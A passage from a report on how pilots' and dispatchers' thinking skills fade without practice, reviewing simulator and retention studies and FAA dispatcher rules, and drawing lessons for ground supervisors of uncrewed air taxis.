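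The original 16 pilots did worse at pure monitoring, which is closer to a supervisor's job. In *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), they watched a colleague fly and were asked to call out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, and 36% of their reported thoughts were unrelated to the flight. They missed 58% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 18% of the rest. A supervisor speaking to a controller about one aircraft is in much the same position when monitoring the others.

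These results cast doubt on one of the remedies in the 747 study, having pilots follow the automation more actively. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a news article about the monitoring study, reports that careful selection or training is unlikely to make people better at watching computers work. A later commentary, *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible. Both may well be right, but the monitoring study did not test any training, and a supervisor does not need perfect attention. It may be sufficient to look at each aircraft often enough to know where it is and what it should do next.

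### Which of these tasks a supervisor still has

Some of the pilots' tasks have no counterpart in a supervision centre. A supervisor does not tune radio beacons, which the pilots did well anyway. The aircraft's computers, not the supervisor, hold its speed and recover it from a stall.

A supervisor must still know where the aircraft is, but has a map. Casner and colleagues took the map away from their pilots, so their error rates do not predict how often a supervisor would get lost. The comparison fits better when the supervisor's map is out of date, for example after a lost link. Wisk plans to fly at about two nautical miles a minute, so five minutes after the link fails, its aircraft could be about ten miles further along its route or on its way to an alternate site. The supervisor has to work out which in order to warn the right controller.

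A supervisor must also know what comes next. The four pilots who read out an altitude and then failed to descend had the right information but did not act on it in time. Similarly, a supervisor might note that a waiting aircraft must leave for its alternate by minute 18, but still be talking to the vertiport manager at minute 19. Software can help by sounding an alarm at the deadline, provided somebody has entered the right deadline and updates it when the wind changes.

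The need to judge whether an indication is true is harder to remove through design. Suppose an aircraft's battery reading sticks at 40%. A supervisor with good systems knowledge would notice that it has not moved for four minutes and estimate the real figure from the time flown. The 747 pilots could check another altimeter across the cockpit, but a supervisor's information mostly arrives through one data link, and a second screen may repeat the same false number. The aircraft's software will probably catch most cases in which two sensors disagree, which would leave the supervisor with cases like the blocked airspeed system, where all the readings are wrong at once.

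John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number because such simulator studies are expensive and difficult. Sixteen is enough to show that a problem is common but not to estimate its rate precisely, since seven pilots out of 16 is compatible with anything from about 20% to 70% of all such pilots.

The study also has no baseline. Nobody had given the same pilots the same tests before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of them may never have been much better. Mengelkoch and colleagues did have a baseline, but their subjects were beginners who stopped flying completely. (The FAA has since funded a study of airline pilots who had been away from flying.)

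All 16 pilots had once learned these skills thoroughly, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings on hand control might not hold if future pilots receive less basic training. Supervisors who have never flown are a more extreme case.

### How fast thinking skills fade

Other work supports the claim that thinking skills fade faster. Gawron describes a simulated spacecraft experiment by Sitterley and Berge (1972) in which people's control of the vehicle declined only moderately during the first three months without practice, but their performance of procedures was much worse after one month.

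*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) estimates how much faster people lose unused cognitive skills than physical ones. It fits a curve to an earlier analysis that pooled 189 data points from 53 studies of unused skills. In the curve, the loss after time *t* is *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*)), where *A* is the eventual loss and *m* sets how quickly it occurs. Half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. After 150 days, about 89% of the eventual cognitive loss and 63% of the physical loss would have occurred.

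That is roughly the five-month gap between diversions in the invented example of the Wisk supervisor. The curve probably overstates the danger in that case, because the supervisor would still follow flights every day and be out of practice only at diverting them. The pooled studies also compared cognitive tasks scored for accuracy with physical tasks scored for speed, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

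Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites the 747 study by Casner and colleagues for a decline of about 30% in cognitive skills over four months without practice, and uses the figure in a formula for how often pilots should train. Casner and colleagues did not measure a decline over any period. The 30% may be a misreading of the share of navigation errors associated with mind-wandering, and the four months may come from the 1971 experiment. With that figure, the formula predicts that a pilot's skill will fall below the chosen threshold of 80% after two and a half months, which would be a poor basis for a supervisor's training schedule.

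*I think, therefore I hit*, a study of brain activity during complex tasks, applies the general claim to drone operators as well. Its introduction states, citing earlier work, that motor skills usually last for years while cognitive skills need constant refreshing.

### Whether thinking skills depend on hand-flying

If people can only maintain their thinking skills by flying, a supervisor without controls will struggle to keep them, and one who has never flown may be unable to develop them at all. If the skills don't depend on flying, supervisors can practise them at a desk.

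One argument that thinking skills depend on manual flying is that flying by hand holds a pilot's attention. The 747 pilots' minds wandered about a third as much on raw data as with the autopilot, so a pilot who flies by hand probably gets more practice in following the flight. Wickens and Kessel's finding that people who control a system by hand are better at detecting its failures also supports this argument. Leonidov's training programme is based on a similar connection, since it is meant to protect both manual skills and the thinking skills that go with them.

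In the 1971 experiment, students forgot less of the procedures they had carried out while steering (a loss of 10 to 11 percentage points) than of those they had done without steering (21 to 28 points). Flying may have reminded them of what to do next. But they lost 17 to 20 points on emergency procedures, which they also did while steering, and some procedures may have been easier than others.

The 747 pilots' results, however, show that hand-flying skill and navigation skill do not always go together. Eleven of the pilots flew by hand with the flight director at least sometimes, but at least ten of them made a navigation error, since only one pilot in the whole group made none. That sort of hand-flying was clearly not enough to preserve their navigation skill. Regular practice on raw data might have done more, but only two pilots practised it, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

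People can also learn and retain some procedures without working controls. Gardlin and Sitterley describe an experiment in which Grimsley taught army trainees a 92-step procedure for a missile control panel. Some trained on a live panel, some on one without power and some on a full-size cardboard copy. Grimsley found no significant difference between the groups in how well they learned the procedure, how much they remembered weeks later or how long they took to relearn it. This is encouraging for inexpensive desktop training, but the trainees followed fixed steps and did not have to make decisions such as choosing between two landing sites.

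The 747 study shows that the usual hand-flying does not maintain navigation skills. It does not show whether a person needs some hand-flying to acquire them, because every pilot in the study had learned to think about flights while flying them. As one of two possible remedies for weakened thinking skills, Casner and colleagues suggested practising the thinking tasks directly, in flight, in refresher training or perhaps on computer-based simulators. A supervisor could practise on a computer-based simulator without ever touching a control column, but the suggestion was for people who already knew how to fly.

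## Airline pilots away from work: knowledge of the automation and setting up a hold

The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested in the 747 simulator were all flying for airlines at the time. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared working airline pilots with others who had not flown an airliner for up to two years. The researchers work for Honeywell, which makes flight computers, and the FAA paid for the study. The pilots who had been away had most trouble remembering how their automation worked and where to find information. But twelve pilots, half of all those tested, set up a holding pattern wrongly, and three of them were still flying for airlines.

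### An inventory of what pilots think about

Before testing anyone, Lubold and colleagues listed the thinking that goes into managing an airliner's flight path. In earlier work, two pilots had talked through their tasks step by step, which produced a list of 19 skills. Five more pilots then reviewed the material, and the researchers cut the list to ten. The finished inventory divides four objectives into 16 thinking tasks. The last column below, which is not part of the inventory, shows what would probably remain of each objective for a supervisor.

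| Objective | The pilot's thinking tasks | What remains for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the plan and prepare the aircraft | Eight checks, including weather, weight, fuel, route and maintenance | The same checks before accepting a flight, often with battery energy in place of fuel |
| Share that understanding | Brief the crew | Brief the colleague who takes over an aircraft |
| Confirm the present position and energy | Identify the actual state, identify the intended state, compare them | The same, for every aircraft on the screen |
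| Confirm where the flight is heading | Identify the actual and intended paths, compare them, decide on any correction | The same, but the correction is a command such as a hold or diversion |

The ten skills are collecting information, assessing its importance, integrating it, interpreting it, estimating, predicting, comparing, planning, communicating and building a mental picture of the situation. The experiment covered six of them, all of which a supervisor would use if the landing pad were blocked. The supervisor would collect the battery level and wind readings, integrate them, estimate how many minutes the aircraft can wait, predict that the pad will still be blocked by then, plan a diversion and communicate it to the controller.

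The inventory also divides knowledge into facts, procedures and general understanding. One fact is that the aircraft diverts by itself when its energy falls to a certain level. Knowing how to call up the landing site it would choose is procedural knowledge. General understanding includes a sense of how a headwind shortens range, which a person builds through training and experience.

Lubold and colleagues based the inventory on a single flight from Atlanta to Boston on a clear day, with little traffic and no emergencies. Fifteen of the 16 tasks therefore consist of checking, comparing or briefing, and only one involves deciding what to do. The inventory is a good guide to the systems knowledge and airspace awareness a supervisor needs on an ordinary day, but a poor guide to judgement, because it has no task like choosing between a distant vertiport and a nearby golf course, or neglecting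 one aircraft to save another.

### Three groups on the same flight

Twenty-four male pilots took part in the experiment, half in an Airbus A320 simulator and half in a Boeing 737 simulator. Eight were current under the US rule on recent experience, which requires three takeoffs and landings within 90 days. Another eight had been away from airline flying for 6 to 12 months, and the last eight for 12 to 24 months. Each group had only four pilots per aircraft type.

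Every pilot made the same simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, which the researchers divided into seven scenarios: reviewing the paperwork, preparing the cockpit, taking off, climbing, holding, descending and landing. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and was told not to volunteer help. After most scenarios, the researchers stopped the simulation to ask the pilot being studied what he had looked at, what he had decided and why. About five months later, 11 of the 16 absent pilots, none of whom had returned to airline work, came back and flew the route again with small changes, such as a different runway.

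The groups differed in age and experience as well as time away. The working pilots were 53 years old on average, and the two groups of absent pilots averaged 63 and 65. US airline pilots had to retire at 65, so many of the absent pilots had probably just retired and had no reason to keep their knowledge fresh. Age might also explain some of their slowness. But the absent pilots had logged about 24,000 flying hours on average, compared with 15,500 for the working pilots, and the extra experience may have hidden some forgetting.

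### Knowledge that faded and knowledge that lasted

Three of the eight pilots who had been away longest took off without switching on the flight director. One noticed within seconds of leaving the ground. The other two took 10 to 15 seconds to notice and then could not remember where the switch was. One of the three also lost track of how the flight computer and the autopilot modes affected each other, so he turned the automation off and flew by hand. That was sensible, but the supervisor of an aircraft without manual controls could not do the same.

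Another pilot, who had been away for less than a year, wondered why his 737 would not accelerate past 220 knots. The departure route had a speed limit, which he had forgotten to brief and had not set his display to show. A supervisor could easily face a similar situation, in which the aircraft is behaving correctly but the screen does not show why. A supervisor who did not know the reason might mistake the behavior for a fault and order an unnecessary landing.

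The absent pilots also forgot where to find information in the flight computer. They generally knew what they wanted, such as the aircraft's weight or the predicted fuel, but had to search through the pages for it. In the 737, pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer to brief the flight and prepare the cockpit. The difference between the longest-absent and the working pilots was statistically significant in the 737 but not in the A320. A nine-minute delay is a minor problem at the gate, but it would use up most of the waiting time of an air taxi that can hold for 12 minutes.

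Pilots also forgot some rules of thumb. An A320 pilot can check a dispatcher's fuel figure by assuming a burn of about 6,000 pounds an hour. Two of the pilots who had been away longest could not fully recall the rules they used to apply, and made up more cautious ones. At the retest, two pilots had trouble with rules they had remembered five months earlier. The equivalent for a supervisor might be the share of the battery that five minutes of holding uses. Without such a figure, a supervisor would find it hard to notice that a computer's estimate is implausible.

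Pilots in all three groups retained other knowledge well. They remembered the standard profile of each phase of flight (the usual sequence of speeds, heights and settings). They still understood how weight and temperature affect an aircraft, and they remembered the mountains around Phoenix and the habits of controllers at Los Angeles. In the first round of tests, all 24 pilots met the altitude restrictions on the way down and landed from a stable approach. One or two years away had not made these very experienced pilots unsafe on a normal flight.

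Lubold and colleagues do not fully explain why some knowledge lasted better. One possible reason is that people remember well-organised material more easily, which is how Gardlin and Sitterley explained the durability of steering. A pilot who understands lift can work out that a heavy aircraft needs a longer runway, but has to memorise which page of a computer shows the fuel prediction. If this is right, designers can reduce how much supervisors have to memorise by keeping important figures on the main screen. It would be harder to display the rules by which the automation changes from one behaviour to another, since there may be too many conditions to show.

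### Estimating and predicting

Lubold and colleagues concluded that collecting, integrating and estimating are more fragile than predicting, planning and communicating. Some of the evidence comes from the climb, when a controller asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet within two minutes, which requires 2,000 feet a minute. Seventeen of the 24 agreed to try. Among the A320 pilots who slowed down in order to climb faster, the working pilots adjusted their speed more often than those who had been away from work the longest. The pilots who had been away the longest also took five to eight seconds longer to respond to the request.

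The calculation was harder at the retest: 5,000 feet in three minutes, or about 1,667 feet a minute. Four pilots who had agreed to do it the first time refused, telling the researchers they did not want to do the maths, and two who had previously refused agreed. Of the five pilots who agreed at the retest, three got the required rate wrong. Their ability to estimate may have faded, but Lubold and colleagues acknowledge that the awkward division could also explain the errors.

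A correct calculation is not always enough to make the right decision. The researchers also asked the pilots whether they would accept a request to climb from 28,000 to 36,000 feet in five minutes. This requires only 1,600 feet a minute, but airliners climb more slowly in thinner air. Of the 24 pilots, 21 said they would refuse. The other three calculated the rate correctly and would have accepted. A supervisor might make a similar mistake by calculating how long an air taxi can wait from the energy it uses in cruise, forgetting the much higher power it needs to land vertically.

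The researchers' counts do not clearly support their division between fragile and durable skills. The researchers counted each sign in the recordings that a pilot was using a skill. During the scenarios, the working A320 pilots showed an average of 25 signs of integrating information, compared with 43 for those away for 6 to 12 months and 33 for those away longer. The figures for estimating were 10, 13 and 13, and the 737 pilots showed the same pattern. By this measure, absent pilots integrated and estimated more than working pilots did. The counts for collecting fell steadily with absence in the 737, from 63 to 54 to 47, but in the A320 they were 75, 90 and 72.

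One explanation is that a practised pilot integrates information automatically and has little to say about it, while a rusty one has to think aloud. Lubold and colleagues suggest something like this for the descent, and it is plausible. But if a low count can mean that a skill has faded and a high count that it has become laborious, the counts cannot show whether a skill has decayed. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how the researchers interpreted particular delays and mistakes.

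Prediction may look durable in this comparison because it survives long breaks, or because many pilots were not using it before their break. During the descent, a controller told the pilots to slow down, which flattened the flight path and left the aircraft too high. The pilots had to extend the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings, and most needed them again later. Only 11 of the 24 then acted before the aircraft displayed a message calling for more drag. These 11 came from all three groups, so absence made no visible difference, but the other 13, some of them still at work, waited for the automation to prompt them.

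### Programming a hold

The fifth scenario began in cruise at 34,000 feet. A message from the airline's dispatcher warned of bad weather at Los Angeles and a likely hold. The controller then told the pilots to hold at a point on their arrival route, in the pattern printed on the chart, and to expect to wait 55 minutes.

A holding pattern is a racetrack-shaped flight path. The chart gives the course towards the holding point (here 221 degrees, roughly south-west), the length of the straight legs (10 nautical miles) and the direction of the turns. When the pilots entered the holding point into the flight computer, it filled in a course that did not match the chart. They had to replace the course and then check the leg length and turn direction.

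All 24 pilots looked at the holding pattern on their map display and seemed satisfied with it, but 12 had entered it wrongly. Most of the A320 errors were in the course. Four pilots entered the wrong leg length, one turned the pattern left instead of right, and one accidentally changed the route. Any neat racetrack pattern looks plausible on a map display, so pilots also needed to compare the numbers with the chart.

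Three of the eight working pilots made an error, compared with six of the eight away for 6 to 12 months and three of the eight away for longer. The pilots away longest did as well as the working pilots, which would be unexpected if absence steadily eroded the skill, so Lubold and colleagues found no clear relationship between errors and time away. But with only eight pilots in each group, they could easily have missed one. Even if absence made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between three pilots and six would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The true error rate among working pilots could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 76%.

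The order of the scenarios may also have helped the absent pilots, who had already prepared the aircraft, taken off and climbed before they reached the hold. The researchers noticed that these pilots' recall improved during the session as they settled back into the cockpit. A supervisor would not have this chance to warm up if their first diversion in five months came without warning.

After setting up the pattern, the pilots had to decide how long they could stay in it. None planned to wait the full 55 minutes, which might have left too little fuel to reach the alternate airport. Some chose a fuel level at which they would leave, then relaxed or chatted with the copilot. Others kept reviewing their options, including a return to Phoenix, where they knew the weather was good. Every group included both kinds of pilot. A supervisor who relaxed after setting a limit could miss a change like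 the headwind in the closed-pad example, which brought every deadline forward.

### Why working pilots got it wrong

The mistakes of the three working pilots are especially relevant to supervisors because these pilots may have had little practice at programming a hold, even though they were still working. The US rule on recent experience counts takeoffs and landings, so a pilot can meet it without entering a single hold. Similarly, a supervisor could watch hundreds of flights without ordering a diversion. However, the study does not report when each pilot had last programmed a hold, so it cannot show that lack of practice caused the errors.

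Lubold and colleagues consider the level a person reaches in initial training one of the main influences on later performance. The pilots may never have learned the task well, in which case the remedy would be a better initial course rather than a refresher.

Relying on a partner is another possible cause. Three pilots discovered their own errors when the interviewers asked where they had found the information or how they had checked the pattern. All three said that on a real flight they would hope and expect the copilot to catch such a mistake. An airline crew can work this way because two people check the same entry. A supervisor working alone would need a colleague to do the second check or software that compares the pattern with the published one.

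The unfamiliar setting may also have made some of the pilots perform worse. None of them knew this arrival route, the copilot was not from their airline, and the A320 pilots sat in the slightly larger cockpit of an A330.

A supervisor would probably not have to enter a course and leg length by hand. A single click might be enough for the aircraft to propose its own pattern. But somebody still has to confirm that the proposal matches what the controller approved, because a pattern that turns the wrong way puts the aircraft in different airspace, possibly with other traffic in it. The pilots failed mainly at this kind of checking, which automation would make easier to skip.

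At the retest, after another five months away, four of the six returning pilots who had got the hold wrong the first time got it right. Lubold and colleagues think the pilots remembered the first session. This is encouraging for training, since one exercise followed by a few pointed questions may have had an effect that lasted five months. But the second hold was at the same point on the same chart, so the pilots may have remembered that particular trap without getting better at checking holds in general.

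### Pilots' views of their own performance

The recordings showed that what some pilots had done differed from what they said they had done. One who had been away for more than a year realised that he "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Everything in the cockpit looked familiar to him, which made it harder to notice how much he had forgotten.

A study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* found a similar gap in basic instrument flying. A check pilot graded thirty airline pilots as they flew five manoeuvres, including a hold, without a flight director, autothrottle or flight computer. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot. They seldom used this skill at work, so they had little recent evidence to correct their opinion.

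Supervisors would also get little feedback from their work. If nearly every flight ends normally, a supervisor with fading skills has the same record as one with excellent skills. Asking supervisors whether they feel ready for a diversion would therefore be a poor way to decide who needs practice.

Workload questionnaires may be no better. After each scenario, the pilots rated its demands on a short form of NASA's Task Load Index, the questionnaire that Wisk and NASA used in their 2026 simulation. Every group's average rating for mental demand was between 2.9 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale, with no significant differences between groups. Yet the researchers thought that the pilots who had been away longest were overloaded at times. These pilots asked for more help and made 64% less small talk than the working pilots, and one apologised for the awkward silence. Either the researchers overestimated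 the strain or the questionnaire missed it, which is a reason not to rely on such ratings alone when judging whether a supervisor is coping.

### Practice and trained self-assessment

Lubold and colleagues recommend regular practice. They think a focused review may be enough to help pilots remember facts, such as which page shows the fuel prediction, but that skills need practice in context. For a supervisor, this would mean rehearsing a diversion with a moving aircraft, a controller on the radio and other flights to watch, instead of answering written questions about diversions.

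At the retest, a checklist, a briefing or a conversation distracted four of the 11 pilots from monitoring the descent, and they had to take extra measures to get back on the planned path. One of the four switched off the autopilot to meet an altitude restriction. Training slides on the National Academies website advise pilots to make the interrupting person or task wait, and to confirm the last completed step before going on. Supervisors could practise this by receiving a call about one aircraft while setting up a hold for another.

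The second recommendation is to train pilots to assess themselves, with the help of video replays, questionnaires and structured debriefings. In the interviews about the hold, asking where a number came from revealed errors in three cases. A general question such as "How did that go?" would probably have missed them. An instructor could likewise ask a supervisor how much energy an aircraft would have had on reaching its alternate and how the supervisor knew, then check the answers against the console's records. Over several exercises, both would learn how far to trust the supervisor's own account.

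The experiment tested neither recommendation, because no group practised between the two sessions and nobody received training in self-assessment. It also cannot show how often pilots should practise. Casner and colleagues pointed out that US rules let a pilot fly by visual rules, without passengers, after almost two years of inactivity, but allow a gap of only six months for instrument flying, which demands more thinking. This difference supports more frequent practice for thinking skills, but it does not set an interval for supervisors.

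### How far the results apply to supervisors

The absent pilots had stopped airline work completely, but a supervisor would still be following flights. Daily monitoring should help a supervisor remember where information is on the screen, so supervisors may have less trouble with this than the pilots had with the flight computer's pages. Monitoring may help less with remembering rarely used automatic behaviours, such as what the aircraft does when both its destination and its alternate are closed. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, examined how skills fade in flight planning, a job that people can do without flying.

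The study is also small, and most of its analysis is qualitative. The researchers calculated that they needed 32 pilots for their statistical tests but had 24, so they gave more weight to patterns in the recordings. Two researchers and a pilot coded the recordings and agreed on 88.8% of their decisions. That is good agreement, but the coders could still have shared a bias. If they knew which pilots had been away, they might have been more likely to interpret a hesitation as forgetting.

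The researchers excluded equipment failures from the simulated flight, so they tested only whether pilots remembered how working automation behaves. A supervisor also has to know how it behaves when part of it fails. Pilots who forgot the normal functions would probably do no better with failures, but the study has no data on this.

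## Flight planning and dispatch: judgement in people who do not fly

Every pilot in the two simulator studies knew how to fly, so the results cannot show whether thinking skills depend on flying. Flight planning involves thinking without flying, because a planner works out the heading, time and fuel at a desk, often with software doing the arithmetic. Volz, a master's student supervised by Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University, interviewed pilots about this thinking. She then tested how well students new to flight planning retained the skill.

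### What planning a flight demands

Volz interviewed six pilots, who averaged 1,100 flying hours: two professionals, three flight instructors and one experienced private flyer. They explained how they plan and where beginners go wrong. They then planned a 174-mile flight in a small Cessna from Ames, Iowa, to Minneapolis, talking through their decisions as they made them.

Volz drew up a list of 13 thinking skills from the pilots' answers. It overlaps with the inventory by Lubold and colleagues (both include estimating, predicting and communicating), but adds some that matter for judgement, such as noticing and prioritising. An experienced pilot notices that a fuel figure looks wrong and goes back to find the mistyped number. The pilots said that beginners tend to trust the software completely. They also do things in the wrong order, such as by planning a whole flight before checking whether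 the destination airport is open.

The pilots also described "get-there-itis", the determination to reach a destination even when conditions are dangerous. A supervisor on the ground has no personal need to arrive, but the passengers do, and the supervisor's employer has a schedule to keep.

Volz concluded from the interviews that calculating and estimating were the skills most likely to fade, partly because beginners find them hard and improve with practice. That is weak evidence, since people also find it hard to learn to ride a bicycle but rarely forget how. The pilots' working habits are more informative. They used software to get the exact figure and checked it with a rough estimate. They thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand first, because doing them teaches a person what a plausible answer looks like. If they are right, a supervisor who has only used software may never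 learn to spot a bad answer.

A problem from Volz's experiment shows the difference between calculating and estimating. An aircraft flies at 165 knots through the air on a course of 300 degrees, with a 38-knot wind from 240 degrees. Its ground speed is about 143 knots. Someone who reverses the wind direction will get about 181 knots. Rejecting that figure takes no calculation, because the wind is partly ahead of the aircraft and must slow it down. Over 30 nautical miles, the error amounts to more than two and a half minutes of flight, which is most of aircraft B's three-minute margin in the closed-pad example.

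### Planning with and without software

Fifty-nine undergraduates started the experiment and 46 finished it. They learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule for flight calculations, and practised until they could answer every question on a test correctly. They then came to five sessions, two weeks apart, and each time answered six questions about heading, ground speed, distance, time and fuel.

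Eighteen students used the slide rule in every session. Another 12 alternated between the slide rule and a tablet program that did the same calculations. The remaining 16 used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the program in the three sessions in between. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
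| Slide rule throughout | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (software) | 45% | 95% (software) | 47% |
| Software in between | 78% | 95% (software) | 97% (software) | 97% (software) | 37% |

All three groups did significantly worse in the last session than in the first. Volz put the average fall at 40 percentage points for the software group and 20 for the slide-rule group, slightly less than the averages in the table imply. The difference between those falls was only just significant (p = 0.045). The slide-rule group finished 13 points ahead of the software group, but this difference was not significant, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 7 points behind to 33 points ahead.

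In the last session, the software group also took about 10 minutes, compared with about 7 for the slide-rule group. The software group found the work more demanding than at the start, while the slide-rule group reported no significant change.

The length of the gap between slide-rule sessions may explain much of this. In their second slide-rule session, students scored 53% after a two-week gap, 45% after four weeks and 37% after eight. No group took eight weeks off from the slide rule without using the software in the meantime, so the experiment cannot show whether the software harmed their skills or just failed to provide practice. Either is a problem for supervisors, who will see software produce the answers every day.

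Some of the apparent decay was probably due to incomplete learning. The slide-rule group kept practising but still lost about 20 points in the first two weeks, then stayed level. A student who gets a perfect test score straight after a lesson can follow the method that day but may not remember it later. The researchers also never told the students which answers were right, so practice may have preserved their mistakes along with their skill.

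The experiment measured only calculation and none of the other skills on Volz's list. Volz suggested that the students' ability to estimate had also declined, but the marking could not show this. One question asked how much fuel an aircraft uses in 3 hours and 20 minutes at 7.5 gallons an hour, which is 25 gallons. A student who wrote 27 would have scored no better than one who wrote 250, although only the second had lost all sense of a reasonable answer. The students also had no chance to notice faulty software, because the researchers gave them step-by-step instructions to prevent errors. Part of what they forgot may have been how to use a slide rule, which no supervisor will need.

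Even so, the study fills a gap left by the airline experiments, because these students had no flying skills to lose. A loss of hand-flying therefore cannot explain why they got worse at planning. After its early drop, the slide-rule group held steady for six weeks at about half the answers right, just by doing calculations at a desk. This suggests that people can maintain at least one of the supervisor's thinking skills without flying, though no airline would accept that level of accuracy.

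### The dispatcher's decisions

Deciding what to do with a correct fuel figure takes judgement, which Volz's students did not need. US airline dispatchers exercise this judgement, though only the pilot controls the aircraft (AirlineGeeks, *Airline Dispatchers*, 2025). *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher then monitors the flight, passes on safety information, and cancels or replans it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely.

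Decisions about fuel show how much the rules leave to the dispatcher. *Fuel supply*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a domestic flight to carry enough to reach its destination, then the most distant alternate airport if it needs one, and then normally to fly for another 45 minutes. *Factors for computing fuel required*, in the same code, requires whoever calculates the fuel to consider wind, traffic delays, a possible missed approach and anything else that could delay the landing, but it does not set how many minutes to allow for traffic.

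Suppose an airliner burns 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour, its flight takes 90 minutes and its alternate is 30 minutes further on. With the 45-minute reserve, it needs 16,500 pounds. Allowing for a 20-minute hold adds 2,000 pounds, and a 40-minute hold adds 4,000. The dispatcher has to judge which delay is realistic. If the allowance is too small, the aircraft could have to divert. Extra fuel costs money to carry and may leave less room for cargo.

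Dispatchers use similar judgement about weather. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires them to be thoroughly familiar with the reported and forecast weather on a flight's route before releasing it. If a storm is expected to leave the destination within an hour, the dispatcher and captain can send the flight with extra fuel for a hold or keep it at the gate. Waiting at the gate doesn't reduce the aircraft's endurance, so it would appeal even more to the supervisor of a battery-powered air taxi.

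Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuing flight in unsafe conditions*, a captain may not continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher believes the flight cannot be completed safely. A dispatcher's doubts can therefore lead to a diversion even after take-off. The captain may still continue, even against the dispatcher's judgement, if the captain sees no safer option, but doing so counts as an emergency.

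Dispatchers need a certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft Dispatchers* lists 13 areas of knowledge for the written test, five of them about weather. The others include air traffic control procedures, aircraft loading, aerodynamics, and decision-making and judgement. Candidates must also pass a practical test, after either a course of at least 200 hours or two years of relevant experience. Former pilots, meteorologists and air traffic controllers can all qualify through experience, and nobody has to show that they can fly. Regulators therefore already accept that a person can learn to make decisions about flights without having been a pilot.

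### Five hours a year on the flight deck

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft dispatcher qualifications* (June 2026 text) requires dispatchers for domestic and flag (mostly international) airline flights to have watched pilots at work for at least five hours in the past 12 calendar months. This applies separately to each group of aircraft they handle, such as jets or propeller aircraft. The dispatcher observes from the flight deck or, if it has no spare seat, from the front of the cabin with a headset or speaker. Extra takeoffs and landings can reduce the time to two and a half hours. Dispatchers may instead observe simulator training, but for the full five hours.

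The FAA treats operating familiarization as a condition of working as a dispatcher. In *Part 121 Aircraft Dispatcher Operating Familiarization* (2021), it told its inspectors to find airlines that were giving dispatchers an extra month to complete it, and to make them stop. Airlines may allow an extra month for refresher training, but not for operating familiarization.

The yearly requirement dates from 1972, when the FAA had to choose between two views of the job. The dispatchers' association wanted dispatchers to spend more time on the flight deck. It argued that they needed to see pilots' techniques, the terrain and how controllers worked in practice for their judgement to be "reliable and respected". It also thought the trips would help them keep their first-hand knowledge of how engines and aircraft perform. The airlines' association replied that dispatchers now mainly planned and coordinated,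 and could learn about procedures and airports better on the ground.

The FAA compromised. It stopped requiring dispatchers to qualify on particular routes, because airliners now flew high above the terrain and navigation had become standardised, but it made the flight-deck observation an annual duty. It did not explain why it chose once a year, and its account of the debate mentions no test of whether dispatchers who had watched pilots made better decisions. The rule is therefore evidence only of what experienced people believed would preserve judgement.

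Watching a crew at work plausibly improves a dispatcher's judgement, and the dispatcher does not need to fly the aircraft to benefit. A dispatcher who has seen a crew prepare to land at a busy airport will know that the crew has no time then to read a long message about a new alternate. Dispatchers also need the captain's respect, because good advice achieves little if the captain ignores it.

A supervisor of aircraft without cockpits has no crew to watch. Riding as a passenger would show what a long hold in gusty weather feels like, but not what the software is doing or why. The five hours might be better spent with the people whose information the supervisor relies on. For instance, a supervisor who had watched ground staff move a damaged aircraft would have a better idea of how far to trust a vertiport manager's estimate of when a pad will reopen.

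### A dispatcher without a captain

Like a supervisor, a dispatcher may watch several aircraft at once and does not operate the flight controls. But dispatchers make decisions about fuel, weather and delays on every shift, and later learn how the flights turned out. A supervisor who orders a diversion about every five months, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would be much less practised than a dispatcher, even with the same certificate and as many years in the job.

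The supervisor's work before takeoff is closer to dispatch, and in Boeing's plan it includes approving each flight plan. At 20 flights a shift, supervisors would get plenty of practice approving plans. But in Volz's study, the group that used software got almost every answer right with it and did badly without it. A supervisor who approves thousands of correct plans could be just as poorly prepared to recognise a wrong one.

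Dispatchers also have more time for many of their decisions. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), guidance for airlines, counts communication with an aircraft as rapid if it takes four minutes or less. Wisk's air taxi would travel about eight nautical miles in that time. Dispatchers can work at this pace because the pilots deal with whatever cannot wait. In an in-flight emergency, the dispatcher's job is normally to alert the captain, then find out and record the captain's decision. Dispatchers may declare an emergency and act by themselves when, for example, they cannot reach the captain. Even if dispatchers had a good record, it would therefore be little evidence of how well a person on the ground makes urgent decisions alone.

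The captain also protects the dispatcher from mistakes. The FAA describes joint responsibility as a way to minimise errors in decisions, and both people must agree before they change the terms of a flight's release. This safeguard can fail if each relies on the other to catch mistakes, as three pilots in the holding exercise said they would. People on the ground can also make a captain's judgement worse. After a fatal airline accident in January 2000, US investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. A captain can resist such a suggestion and has a personal interest in doing so, but a supervisor hears it from an employer and lacks that interest because they are not on board.

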